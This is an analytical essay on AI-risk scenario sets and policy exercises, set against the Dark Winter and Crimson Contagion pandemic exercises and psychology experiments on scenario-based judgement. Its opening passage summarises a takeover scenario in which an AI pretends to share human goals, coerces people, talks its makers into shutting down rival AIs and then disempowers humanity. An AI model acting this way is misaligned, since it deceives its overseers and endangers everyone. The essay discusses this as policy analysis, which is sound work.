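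In Rogue ASI, careful companies lose to reckless ones. The resulting AI needs people to act for it at first, so it hires, threatens or persuades them. It pretends to share human goals, offers useful inventions, and may convince its makers that competing AIs are dangerous and must be shut down. Once it can build its own factories, it destroys or disempowers humanity.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota put prevention first because they think it would most likely be too late to stop an AI once it could outthink humanity. They want no one to build superintelligence until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable. They also want governments to be prepared to destroy a data centre or shut down much of the internet as a last resort, and to have paper records and isolated computers ready to keep society running. RAND's players also wanted shutdown powers, but they discovered the need during the simulated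 crisis.

Participants also found superintelligence under human control alarming. Those who discussed an American monopoly named nuclear war as the main risk, since an adversary might strike before the gap grew too wide. They added that merely believing someone had superintelligence could start a conflict. Some of those who discussed a Chinese monopoly called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen", and the group identified no benefits. Participants did debate the benefits of an American monopoly, a difference that probably owes much to the exercise being held in Canada.

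The report's main finding is that governments must prepare for the full range of futures, including superintelligence within five years. The discussion could not have established this, because the organisers had decided which futures people would discuss. Cass-Beggs and da Mota support the finding with a separate argument that even if the chance were only 5 per cent, the consequences would be so large that having no plan would be irresponsible. This argument is convincing for plans, which cost little, but expensive measures need a better estimate of the odds.

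Cass-Beggs and da Mota divide policies into "no regrets" measures, such as incident monitoring, which help in most futures, and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one. The usual advice is to carry out the no-regrets measures and keep the bets ready, but they suggest that governments may need to implement both as soon as possible. Some of the bets conflict, so a government can prepare for them all but cannot fully carry them all out. For example, the bet for the AI Stall scenario is to remove regulatory obstacles to rapid adoption, while the Precarious Precipice scenario may call for international limits on adoption.

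### Best in one future or acceptable in all

The invented scores below rate three policies from 0 (useless or harmful) to 10 in four of CFG's futures:

| Policy | Plateau | Big AI | Arms Race | Takeoff | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up AI adoption | 9 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4.75 | 0 |
| Halt training of stronger AI | 1 | 3 | 7 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Monitor incidents and plan for emergencies | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 5 |

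Although monitoring isn't the best policy in any single future, it has the highest average and by far the best worst case, because each of the other policies does badly in at least one future. An official convinced by a single takeoff scenario would choose the halt, and would have given up a lot for very little benefit if progress then stalled.

The simple average treats the four futures as equally likely. Let p be the chance of Takeoff, and divide the rest equally among the other three. The expected scores are then

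adoption: 19/3 × (1 − p)

halt: 11/3 × (1 − p) + 9p

monitoring: 17/3 × (1 − p) + 5p

Faster adoption scores best if p is below about 12 per cent, monitoring (the "robust" choice) if p is between about 12 and 33 per cent, and the halt if p is above 33 per cent. An official who refuses to estimate p but picks monitoring for its average score has in effect assumed that p is 25 per cent.

The result also depends on the scoring scale. Suppose that fast adoption scored −100 in Takeoff because it put a misaligned AI in charge of banks and power grids. At a 5 per cent chance of Takeoff, its expected score would fall from about 6 to 1, while monitoring would stay at 5.6. This illustrates Cass-Beggs and da Mota's argument that a small chance of takeover can determine which policy scores best. In practice, a government could also combine policies by monitoring incidents now and building the inspection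 and legal powers that a later halt would need.

### Futures without probabilities

Neither the British set nor CFG's gives likelihoods for its scenarios. The Government Office for Science argues that calculating probabilities does not remove this kind of uncertainty. CFG considered adding likelihoods but wanted readers to take each possibility seriously. Both have a point, since an official who saw "5 per cent" beside Take-Off might skip it. Presenting several scenarios also makes it harder to mistake one for a forecast, as readers did when they took the title of AI 2027 as a date for the end of the world. Psychologists have run experiments on whether reading several scenarios reduces the influence of any single one.

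But people who use the scenarios have to judge likelihood anyway. When Britain's health department adapted the government's set, it assumed highly capable AI and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. That was probably sensible, but nobody had to defend this judgement of likelihood with a number. Another department could just as easily drop Take-Off, and its planning would then leave out the dangerous future.

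Without probabilities, it is also unclear how new evidence should change the set. In CFG's Plateau scenario, progress has slowed markedly by late 2026. METR, however, found progress at Anthropic speeding up. A plateau could still come later, but it deserves less weight than it had when CFG finished its stories in April 2025. The British guidance recommends deciding in advance what to measure to tell which future is approaching. That would help more if each indicator came with a rough estimate of how much it should shift the odds.

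A set of scenarios can also leave out a future that some forecasters expect. AI does not outperform experts at virtually all mental work before 2029 in any of the five British scenarios. If the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts are right, a department could test its policy against all five and still be unprepared for 2027.

The three sets are not independent of one another or of AI 2027. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Cass-Beggs and da Mota were among CFG's 20 experts, and CFG used AI 2027's projections of computing power for its own estimates. The sets' agreement that a takeoff is possible is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Officials could get more from the sets by giving the scenarios rough probabilities taken from forecasters who disagree, and checking whether the preferred policy changes.

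## Dark Winter and Crimson Contagion, two earlier exercises with known effects

American officials took part in two pandemic exercises long enough ago that their effects are now known. Dark Winter, a smallpox exercise in June 2001, presented a single scenario to a dozen prominent people, and the president announced a vaccination campaign 18 months later. Crimson Contagion tested the federal and state response to pandemic flu in August 2019, five months before Covid-19 reached the United States.

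### Smallpox in Oklahoma City

The Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense held Dark Winter at Andrews Air Force Base with three partner institutes. According to Lakoff's *Unprepared*, a book on global health emergencies, biodefence experts had been warning officials about biological attacks for years. Many officials remained unconvinced, because nobody had ever carried out a mass biological attack and the likelihood of one was almost impossible to assess. The organisers hoped an exercise would persuade them.

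In Dark Winter, twelve current and former senior officials played the National Security Council. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president, former CIA director James Woolsey played the CIA director, and Governor Frank Keating of Oklahoma played himself. The organisers chose them partly because serving officials would trust their conclusions. More than a hundred people watched, including journalists.

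In the scenario, attackers release smallpox in three shopping malls and infect 3,000 people. On 9 December the players learn of 20 confirmed cases and a national supply of 12 million vaccine doses. They choose ring vaccination, in which patients' contacts and the health workers who deal with them are vaccinated, and set some doses aside for the armed forces. Six days later there are 2,000 cases, crowds are rioting at vaccination sites, and only 1.25 million doses remain. By 22 December there are 16,000 cases and 1,000 deaths, and the vaccine has run out. In a last briefing, the players hear a projection of 3 million cases and 1 million deaths by early February if nothing stops the spread.

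In the script of *Dark Winter* (Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, 2001), the players learn at their second meeting that political pressure has led to wider vaccination. Three states have received a million doses each and 12 others half a million each, nine million in all. O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby (2002) say in *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* that the players' decisions shaped the story as far as possible, but here the designers used three quarters of the vaccine stock on a broader policy than the players had chosen at their first meeting. Lakoff goes further and says that no decision open to the players could have averted disaster.

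### Ten infections per patient, or three

The projection of 3 million cases depends heavily on how many people each patient infects. The designers assumed 10, based on European outbreaks between 1958 and 1973, according to CIDRAP News' *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002). Lakoff says they looked at 34 outbreaks and modelled theirs on one in Yugoslavia in 1972 because its rate would produce a growing crisis, not because it was the most likely. The players saw a slide with an even higher figure, 13 to 20 people historically infected by a single case.

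Most published figures are lower. J. Michael Lane, who had run the smallpox eradication programme at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), told Scientific American (*Uncertain Threat*) that patients rarely infected more than two or three people. They became infectious only once they had symptoms, and by then most felt too ill to get out of bed. According to a National Academies report, a patient seldom infected as many as five people. Meltzer, Damon and colleagues (2001) assumed three in *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon*, a study led from the CDC.

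Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Lane was describing real outbreaks, in which some people were immune and doctors isolated the sick. Modellers often start from R₀, the average number of people a patient would infect if nobody were immune and nobody intervened. *Modeling for a Smallpox-vaccination Policy against Possible Bioterrorism in Japan* cites an estimated R₀ of 4.52 to 10.1, so 10 is not absurd. But Dark Winter's designers assumed about 20 per cent of Americans were still immune. If each patient infects 10 people in such a population, R₀ is 12.5 (10/0.8), which is above that range.

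The Yugoslav outbreak was also an odd model for an outbreak in the United States. Barrett (2006) points out in *Dark Winter and the Spring of 1972* that 71 per cent of the patients were from Kosovo, a poor province with few health services, where up to 30 per cent of people were unvaccinated. The man who brought the virus home apparently infected 11 people, but none of the 37 passengers on his bus or the 21 members of his household.

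The effect of the assumption grows with each round of infection. If 3,000 people catch smallpox in the attack and each patient infects r others, the number of new cases after three rounds is 3,000 × r³:

| Each patient infects | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 5 | 15,000 | 75,000 | 375,000 |
| 3 | 9,000 | 27,000 | 81,000 |

A rate about three times higher makes the third round 37 times larger. The top row matches the projection in the script, where the numbers are described as "highly speculative". For Atlantic Storm, a later smallpox exercise, the Center for Health Security (2022) lists a rate of 3 for the first round and 0.25 for the second. At those rates, the 3,000 original patients would infect 9,000 people, who would infect 2,250, and the outbreak would already be shrinking.

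The assumed transmission rate also affects whether the vaccine runs out. The script allows 100 contacts for each case. At a rate of 3, the original 3,000 cases grow to a total of 120,000 after three rounds, with 12 million contacts. The stock would just cover them, even if vaccination did nothing to slow the disease. At a rate of 10, there are 333,000 cases after only two rounds, and their 33 million contacts would exceed the stock.

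The lower transmission rate undercuts the figure of a million deaths but still supports buying more than 12 million doses of vaccine. Meltzer and colleagues found that health workers in past outbreaks had given a median of 2,155 doses per case, because they vaccinated far more people than the patients' contacts. At that number of doses per case, 12 million doses would run out after about 5,600 cases. Assuming three infections per patient and an attack that infected only 100 people, they estimated that the country should hold 40 million doses.

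### From the exercise to the vaccination campaign

Dark Winter reached powerful people quickly. According to the Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*, Nunn told a House hearing on 23 July 2001, seven weeks before the September 11 attacks, that "our lack of preparation is a real emergency". Vice President Dick Cheney, homeland security chief Tom Ridge and leading members of Congress were briefed, according to Lakoff. Defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld cited the exercise several times. Randall Larsen, one of its designers, recalls in Recoil Offgrid's *Operation Dark Winter* that the White House asked for a briefing about nine days after September 11.

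The fullest account of what happened next is by Rose (2006), in *How Did the Smallpox Vaccination Program Come About?*, who interviewed CDC officials and their advisers. With details from the script and CIDRAP News, it gives this sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Before June 2001 | The CDC orders 40 million doses of vaccine |
| June 2001 | CDC advisers call the risk of an attack low and recommend vaccinating only laboratory workers; Dark Winter takes place |
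| September–October 2001 | The September 11 attacks, then anthrax in the post |
| November 2001 | The CDC still has no plan to vaccinate health workers in advance |
| March 2002 | A manufacturer is under contract for 209 million doses |
| June 2002 | The advisers recommend vaccinating some health workers, perhaps 10,000 to 20,000 people |
| Summer 2002 | Two administration officials speak of 500,000 |
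| December 2002 | President Bush announces the campaign |

Dark Winter cannot have started the stockpiling, because the script mentions the order for 40 million doses. At most it influenced the later increase, and the attacks of autumn 2001 better explain much of that. *The Dark Winter of Biological Terrorism* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2002) describes how the anthrax letters turned a specialist subject into constant news. The health department's spending on civilian biodefence rose from $271 million to nearly $3 billion in a year.

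The anthrax attacks are a poorer explanation for the smallpox vaccination campaign. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, and Rose reports that most public health experts saw no obvious reason to think the letters had made a smallpox attack more likely. Dark Winter may have directed officials' attention to smallpox, but the people Rose interviewed consistently pointed to Iraq, which the administration suspected of having biological weapons and was preparing to fight. Some said the vice president's office was especially keen on vaccination as a way to deter an attack.

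The exercise may have reinforced this suspicion. In the script, Iraq has resumed work at a suspect vaccine plant, and a defector whose testimony the players' briefers call "highly credible" blames Iraq for the attack. Barrett objects that this brought a political agenda into the exercise and risked discrediting its other lessons if the suspicion proved false, which it did.

Dark Winter probably had some of its influence through people involved in it. Donald Henderson, who had founded the Hopkins centre, and Jerome Hauer, who played the head of FEMA in the exercise, were both senior health officials by the summer of 2002. They were the two who spoke of 500,000 vaccinations. But Henderson had been warning about smallpox since the 1990s, so he did not need Dark Winter to persuade him.

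Barrett writes that briefings for the vice president won support for the campaign, but his source is SourceWatch, a volunteer-edited website. Rose found little documentary evidence of how the White House reached its decision. Dark Winter probably helped make smallpox the disease that officials feared most. It is much less likely that the exercise alone would have produced a campaign, since the CDC was still not planning one nearly five months later.

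### Half a million planned, 39,000 vaccinated

The campaign's first stage was supposed to vaccinate about 500,000 health workers in 30 days, and the second up to 10 million health and emergency workers. After nearly a month, 7,000 people had received the vaccine. By the end of 2003 the total was roughly 39,000, about 8 per cent of the first-stage target, and the campaign had stalled. These figures exclude a separate military programme.

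Health workers had reasons to refuse. The government had no effective plan to compensate people injured by the vaccine, and in March 2003 the CDC began receiving reports of heart problems, including heart attacks and inflammation of the heart muscle. Officials at first doubted that the vaccine was responsible. Reports emerged in April that a military reservist had died after receiving both smallpox and anthrax vaccines.

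CDC officials later said the campaign had vaccinated enough people to respond to an outbreak. The final number was close to the 40,000 Lane had wanted from the start, though he had meant to choose who was vaccinated. About half of the vaccinations took place in just eight states.

Officials needed to know the vaccine's likely harm, the chance of an attack and how much vaccination would help in one to judge whether vaccinating 500,000 people was worthwhile. Dark Winter's briefers put serious complications at up to one in 5,000, or about 100 cases, but the advisers had no estimate of the chance of an attack. According to Relias Media's *Is fear of airborne smallpox behind the federal government's desire for more health care immunizations?*, someone noted during the advisers' discussions that they had never before recommended a vaccine without knowing the risk of the disease.

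The infection rate affects the third quantity. Suppose, for illustration, that the campaign would prevent 10,000 serious cases in an outbreak where each patient infects 10 people. The campaign would then prevent more harm than it causes if the chance of an attack is above 1 per cent (100/10,000). If each patient infects three people instead, the outbreak is 37 times smaller after three rounds. If the benefit shrinks in proportion, the chance of an attack would have to be above 37 per cent. An official who thought an attack had a 5 per cent chance would support the campaign in the first case and oppose it in the second.

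### The designers' defence

O'Toole and colleagues wrote that their figures "were not intended to be definitive mathematical predictors". In *Dr. Peggy Hamburg Testifies Senate Governmental Affairs Committee*, Hamburg, who had played the health secretary, called the exercise a worst case that still exposed weaknesses the country had to address. Larsen later called the dispute over the infection rate irrelevant, because the exercise's purpose was to find out whether the country was prepared. He remembered the rate as three, which contradicts the published account.

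They have a good case for several of the lessons. Players did not know who had the final say over quarantine, and Keating told the others that the governors would not let them turn states into "leper colonies". That conflict would arise at any infection rate, and so would the shortage of isolation rooms, though it would be less severe in a smaller outbreak. But the rate does affect how much vaccine to buy and how many people to vaccinate before an attack, which officials went on to decide.

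The designers' caveats also got lost in retellings. A policy paper from Harvard's Belfer Center said the script "was no wild fantasy" and rested on established scientific knowledge of the virus. That is true of the symptoms and the death rate, but readers would have assumed it also applied to the million deaths.

### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran a series of pandemic flu exercises over much of 2019. The main one, from 13 to 16 August, was a functional exercise, in which staff practise using their real procedures and operations centres. It involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 74 local health departments and regional coalitions, 87 hospitals and the White House National Security Council.

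In the Crimson Contagion scenario, tourists catch a new flu virus in China and carry it home, and the first American case appears in Chicago. The exercise begins 47 days later. Forecasters expect 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die. The stockpiled vaccine does not match the virus, but it can serve as a first dose.

The players had to use the laws, budgets and supplies that existed, so most of what went wrong was already wrong outside the story. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) sets out the main problems:

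- HHS was supposed to lead the response but had no power to give other departments tasks, and no money to pay them for their help.
- It would need more than $10 billion at once for vaccines and other supplies, and any delay would let other countries buy them first.
- American factories could not make enough masks, needles, vaccines or drugs, and imports would not fill the gap.
- Officials were unsure how to use the Defense Production Act to increase production.
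- States did not know how to ask for supplies, or why the federal government turned down some requests.

HHS and FEMA tracked events on different computer systems, and both sent briefings to the White House, so it was unclear which briefings were official. Schools closed at different times in different states, which confused people further. But senior officials managed to meet remotely, and HHS and FEMA learned more about what each other could do.

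### What remained unfixed when Covid-19 arrived

In a cover letter to the Crimson Contagion after-action report, dated 9 December 2019, Robert Kadlec, the HHS official in charge, asked readers to turn the solutions they had agreed on into written policies and plans. China reported the first cluster of Covid-19 cases about three weeks later. The report credits the exercise with "significant strides" on coordination between departments, but says the government still had to put the procedures in writing. The gaps in funding and manufacturing also remained.

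In March 2020 the New York Times obtained a draft of the findings. Its article, reprinted by Pulse Uganda as *Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded*, describes federal agencies competing over who was in charge and hospitals struggling to find out what equipment was available. According to HuffPost's summary, the administration had done little about many of the lessons.

Five months was not enough to build mask factories, and Congress would have had to approve most of the money. But lawyers could have spent that time working out whether the president could use the Stafford Act, the main disaster relief law, for a naturally occurring disease. This question had confused players both in this exercise and earlier in the series. President Trump used the act for Covid-19 in March 2020, so the government could have settled the question before the emergency.

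Crimson Contagion simulated a flu pandemic. Covid-19 is not flu, and no stockpiled vaccine could serve even as a first dose against it. Most of the exercise's findings still applied, because a country that cannot make enough masks for a flu pandemic will also run short in a pandemic of another respiratory disease.

### Why one exercise had more influence

Dark Winter's organisers sought an audience by inviting the press, making a video and sending famous players to testify before Congress. The real attacks that autumn made people listen. The organisers' request was also fairly simple, since a government can order vaccine with a single contract. HHS, by contrast, told readers of its Crimson Contagion report to keep it in a locked container, and released it in September 2020 only because of a freedom of information request. Several of the report's findings called for new powers or money, which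 only Congress could provide.

Two cases cannot show which of these differences mattered most, but the quality of the evidence does not explain the result. Dark Winter's most memorable number was also its most disputed, and hardly anyone could have disputed Crimson Contagion's finding that the country made too few masks. Rose notes that scenarios and exercises had encouraged experts to ask how vulnerable the country was instead of how likely an attack was. Asking about vulnerability is a reasonable way to find gaps, but a country is vulnerable to far more disasters than it can afford to prepare for, and some preparations, like this vaccine, do harm even if the disaster never comes.

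### No past outbreaks to check against

Like the biodefence experts of the 1990s, people who brief officials on AI takeover have to describe an event that has never happened. But smallpox had a long history, so Lane could say from experience that 10 infections per patient was too many, and anyone could look up the 34 European outbreaks and argue about them. No comparable records exist for the numbers that designers and facilitators choose in AI games, such as how fast an escaped AI spreads, so a critic who thinks a number is too pessimistic can cite only indirect evidence.

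A disputed assumption could therefore go unchallenged for longer in AI policy than it did in Dark Winter. Organisers can partly compensate by publishing their numbers and repeating the calculation with different ones. Officials would have wanted more smallpox vaccine whether the transmission rate was 3 or 10. If they would likewise want the same measure whether an AI needs two days or two months to spread, the case for it does not depend on the assumed speed. If the recommendation changes with the numbers, organisers should tell officials before they act on it.

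Findings like Crimson Contagion's carry over more easily, because people can check them against current laws, budgets and inventories. But the question about the Stafford Act was still unresolved when the pandemic began. So if an AI exercise finds a similar gap, it will need an improvement plan that assigns the gap to an official with the power to close it.

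## What experiments show about detailed stories and role-play

Psychologists and forecasting researchers have run small experiments on many of the effects people hope for or fear from AI scenarios and exercises. Many of these experiments have a comparison group, which RAND's games and Intelligence Rising lack. Most are about floods, fisheries or pay disputes, and very few are about AI.

### The probability of a detailed story

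Adding a detail to a story cannot raise its probability. Every future in which A and B both happen is also a future in which B happens, so P(A and B) ≤ P(B). If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent.

This arithmetic gives the chance of the exact sequence of events in AI 2027, which is not enough to dismiss the scenario, because the broad outcome may be reachable by many routes. Suppose only three of the ten steps are necessary for an AI takeover: somebody builds a capable enough AI, it has goals its developers did not intend, and nobody stops it in time. The other seven, such as China's theft of the model, describe one way this could happen, and other events could take their place. If the steps are independent, the chance that all three necessary ones happen is 0.8³, or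 51 per cent. The chance of takeover is then between 11 per cent, if no other event could replace a failed step, and 51 per cent, if one always could.

This defence is easy to abuse. If an author can call every failed detail replaceable, no evidence can count against the forecast, so the author needs to say in advance which steps are necessary.

### An invasion of Poland

In the early 1980s the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman showed that people often judge a detailed story more likely than one part of it. They asked 93 people about the tennis champion Björn Borg, who had just won Wimbledon for the fifth time. The question was whether, if he reached the next final, he was more likely to lose the first set or to lose the first set but win the match. The second outcome is one case of the first, so it cannot be more likely, but 72 per cent ranked it higher, presumably because it sounded more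 like Borg.

Professionals made the same kind of error. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance both that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would suspend relations. The first group's average was 0.14 per cent and the second's was 0.47 per cent, more than three times as high.

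Giving a cause makes an event easier to believe. In another test, students read about a businessman under police investigation. They ranked "killed one of his employees" as less likely than a version that added that he did it to stop the employee from talking to the police. Tversky and Kahneman found that adding a motive makes an event seem likelier, especially when the motive explains the event well, is fairly likely in itself, and would not have come to mind otherwise. Scenario writers look for causes like this. AI 2027's account of how training gave Agent-4 its goals makes the takeover easier to understand, and probably also makes it seem likelier than simply stating that an AI might take over would.

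The two groups of forecasters could not both have been right, but the experiment cannot show which was wrong. The invasion may have made the second group's estimate too high, or it may have improved their judgement by reminding them of a way relations could break down that the first group had overlooked. Likewise, if an official puts the chance of takeover at 1 per cent before reading AI 2027 and at 10 per cent afterwards, a briefer cannot tell which estimate is better. The briefer can detect only a simpler error, by asking for the chance of the particular story as well as the chance of takeover by any route. An official who gives the story the higher number is mistaken, because the story is one of those routes.

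The wording of the question also matters. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 per cent wrongly gave the second group the higher figure. Only 25 per cent did so when asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, and 11 per cent when they also had to estimate how many were over 55. Psychologists still disagree about what this means. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, describes Gerd Gigerenzer's view that many such biases disappear when people think in frequencies. Whether or not he is right, the reduction in errors is useful to a briefer. But 100 possible futures are harder to picture than 100 men in a survey, and nobody can check the estimates afterwards by counting futures.

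Stories can also make people underrate a danger. Tversky and Kahneman point out that thinking in scenarios favours an outcome reached by a chain of likely steps, such as a plan's success, over one that could happen in many unlikely ways, such as its failure. *Plan A* is a single story of success, while its possible failures are scattered across many short objections, so a reader may be left too hopeful. Someone who considers routes to an AI takeover one at a time, and finds each far-fetched, may be too hopeful for the same reason.

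### Events that are easy to imagine

Kahneman and Tversky used the term "simulation heuristic" for judging how likely an event is by how easily one can imagine it unfolding. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning*, a guide for managers, recommends their 1982 chapter on the heuristic as an account of how people generate predictions.

Merely imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then rated the candidate it had imagined winning as more likely to win than the other group did. In 1985, Steven Sherman and colleagues found an exception when they had students imagine catching an invented disease. Imagining the disease made it seem more likely when its symptoms were familiar, like headaches and aching muscles, but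 when the symptoms were hard to picture, like an inflamed liver, the effort made it seem less likely.

Neither experiment involved experts or long stories, but if the results carry over, officials will find a scenario in which an AI empties bank accounts more persuasive than one in which it builds nanotechnology, regardless of which is more likely. A scenario with a strange ending could leave readers more sceptical than one with no ending.

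Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, a Brookings paper on how security officials use fiction about AI, worry about the opposite problem, that officials will take vivid stories too seriously. Fear leads people to treat a possible event as a probable one. Even officials who commission several scenarios often settle on one and adjust everything else to it. The AI Futures Project gives a similar warning about its own method. Montgomery and Nelson cite Nancy Kanwisher's count that 90 per cent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Planning for it helped to put missiles on hair-trigger alert, which made accidental war more likely. An AI policy based on one story could do similar damage, for instance if fear of a Chinese lead persuaded officials to cut safety tests.

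One proposed remedy is a "minimal rewrite of the future", which excludes stories that depend on breakthroughs or on methods that do not yet exist. This would make scenarios less speculative, but scenarios that followed it strictly in 2020 would have left out much of the progress in AI since then.

### Do scenarios change experts' minds?

Scenario planners hope that working through several futures will make people less sure of their own forecasts. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) found only three earlier experiments on how scenarios affect managers' judgement, all with students. Two of them measured confidence, and their results conflicted. In *Multiple Scenario Development* (Schoemaker, 1993), business students gave wider ranges for quantities such as future market share after using scenarios.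 Schoemaker suggested that one bias can correct another, because the appeal of a good story makes people consider futures that overconfidence would have ruled out. In Kuhn and Sniezek's experiment, psychology students became more confident in their fifty-year forecasts of quantities such as Chicago's murder rate. Only Kuhn and Sniezek had a control group, but Schoemaker's students knew more about what they were forecasting.

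Phadnis and colleagues worked with experts picked by American transport agencies to advise on real investments in roads, railways and ports over the next 30 years. Each expert spent a morning on one scenario and, in the afternoon, heard how the investments had fared in the other scenarios. The experts answered the same questions before reading anything and at the end, and in two of the three workshops the researchers also compared their answers after the morning session.

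Overall confidence did not change. At one port it averaged 81 per cent both before and after, although the experts revised 198 of their 285 judgements. But the morning's scenario affected what they recommended. When experts changed their view of an investment that looked useful in their scenario, 63 per cent of the changes were in its favour, compared with 47 per cent of changes overall. When the investment looked wasteful, 69 per cent of the changes went against it, compared with 53 per cent overall.

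The organisers assigned experts to scenarios at random within each type of organisation, so the scenario probably caused a good part of this shift. The evidence would be stronger if a control group had answered the questions twice without a scenario. The experts' own votes also helped decide which investments counted as useful, so the link may look stronger than it is.

Even an unlikely scenario can change minds in this way. An official who works through an AI takeover may see more merit in shutdown powers afterwards, while a colleague who works through a Chinese breakthrough may see more merit in subsidies for AI companies. RAND's players in Robot Insurgency and Two Moonshots differed roughly along these lines. Scenarios had less effect on people who had already made up their minds. Experts who were certain at the start revised about 36 per cent of their judgements after one scenario, while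 less certain experts revised around 70 per cent. Part of that gap comes from the scale, because someone already certain cannot become more certain.

Hearing several scenarios made experts somewhat more willing to keep their options open. In the third workshop, 27 experts chose between funding particular projects at once and more flexible arrangements. The least flexible option's share of their choices fell from 65 per cent to 50. *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017) reports a similar result from a study with a comparison group. Participants used either scenarios or a forecast to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery. Both groups explored the options in much the same way, but those with scenarios more often chose strategies that performed well across the whole range of uncertainty.

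This is the best evidence for writing several AI scenarios instead of one, though flexibility is less useful if takeoff is fast. A government that keeps its options open until an AI has escaped may have none left, whereas a fishery manager who sees stocks falling can still cut the catch next season.

Even a set of several scenarios can be too mild. British planners usually ask for futures that are extreme but still "plausible". In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) asked people for high and low estimates of quantities such as British deaths from further waves of coronavirus. People asked for "plausible" extremes gave much the same numbers as people asked for "probable" ones. Only the word "surprising" produced more extreme estimates. A planner who wants officials to consider a very fast takeoff should therefore ask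 what would surprise them. The answers will cover a wider range, but the experiment did not test whether they are more accurate.

Another way to reduce people's confidence in a forecast they favour is to have them argue against it. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues, reviewing earlier experiments, report that reasons against a person's preferred prediction affected confidence more than reasons for it. People seldom look for opposing reasons unless asked.

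### Role-play as a way to predict decisions

In 1999 a New Zealand electricity company, Contact Energy, had its executives play the managers of rival generators in a new market. The players behaved so differently from what the executives had expected that the company ignored the result. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) cites one of the company's managers as saying that the role-play turned out to be right. *Role Playing* (2020) describes how senior American officers used role-play to test the bombing of North Vietnam and found that limited bombing would fail. The president and his advisers chose limited bombing anyway, and it failed.

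People remember such stories because the role-play was right, and nobody keeps a list of the times it was wrong. Kesten Green's experiments are better evidence because he counted the failures as well as the successes. He took real disputes whose outcomes he knew, disguised most of them, and listed the decisions the parties could have reached. Students read a role and a description of the dispute, met in character for up to about an hour, and reported which decision they had reached. Other students, and experts in game theory (the mathematical study of strategic choice), read the same material and picked the decision they thought most likely.

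In the first study, covering six disputes, the role-plays matched the real decision 64 per cent of the time, the game theorists 37 per cent and the other students 28 per cent. Critics suggested that the disputes had been hard on game theorists. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, therefore added three of kinds that game theorists had themselves studied, and combined them with five of the original six:

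| Dispute | Chance | Students alone | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists and their government | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American footballers' pay | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Appliance maker and supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Telephone company takeover | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Investment in steel plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| One employee's pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
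| Iraq and Syria over river water | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses' pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

Role-play did best in all eight disputes. The most common result across several role-plays was right for every dispute except the artists', which is a good reason to repeat a game before trusting its result. Before hearing the results, 77 academics, managers and others with an interest in conflicts guessed that game theorists would be right half the time and role-players 40 per cent of the time.

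Interacting in role seems to matter more than trying to see things from the other side. In *Role Thinking*, naval postgraduates and students considered how each party would view a dispute, but did not act it out. Their forecasts were right 31 and 33 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for guessing. Groups that acted out the same nine disputes were right 60 per cent of the time. Expertise by itself does not help much either. Green's *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* found that experts using unaided judgement did little better than novices, and that the more experienced experts did no better than the rest.

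These results favour exercises over stories that one person writes alone, because an author imagining what the President and the company's chief executive would do is in much the same position as the naval postgraduates. They also partly answer the complaint that players in AI exercises know too little about the people they play, because the people who played nurses and managers for Green were mostly students. When he gave the leading roles in the steel dispute to natural leaders and people good with figures, those groups did no better than the others.

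The later studies are not fully independent replications, because they come from Green and a small circle of collaborators and reuse many of the same disputes. Their averages of 60, 62 and 64 per cent therefore support one another less than three separate results would. The relevant sample size is the number of disputes, which never exceeds nine. People also wrote some of the descriptions after the outcomes were known, which could have made the right answer easier to reach, though every method used the same text.

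### Why success may not extend to an AI

Green's role-players were predicting how other people would behave, so they could draw on their own experience, as when a student playing a nurse knows how it feels to be underpaid. Nobody knows what, if anything, it is like to be a misaligned AI, so whoever plays one has to make up both its aims and its abilities.

Green's players also chose from a short list, so a random guess was right more than a quarter of the time, but an AI exercise has no such list. In a pay dispute, the parties' decision is the outcome, while the outcome of an AI exercise also depends on facts about technology, such as how fast a model can copy itself, which a facilitator has to supply. Green could write accurate briefings because the disputes were real. The nurses' chief negotiator, for example, checked the description of that dispute, which no one can do for a briefing about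 2028.

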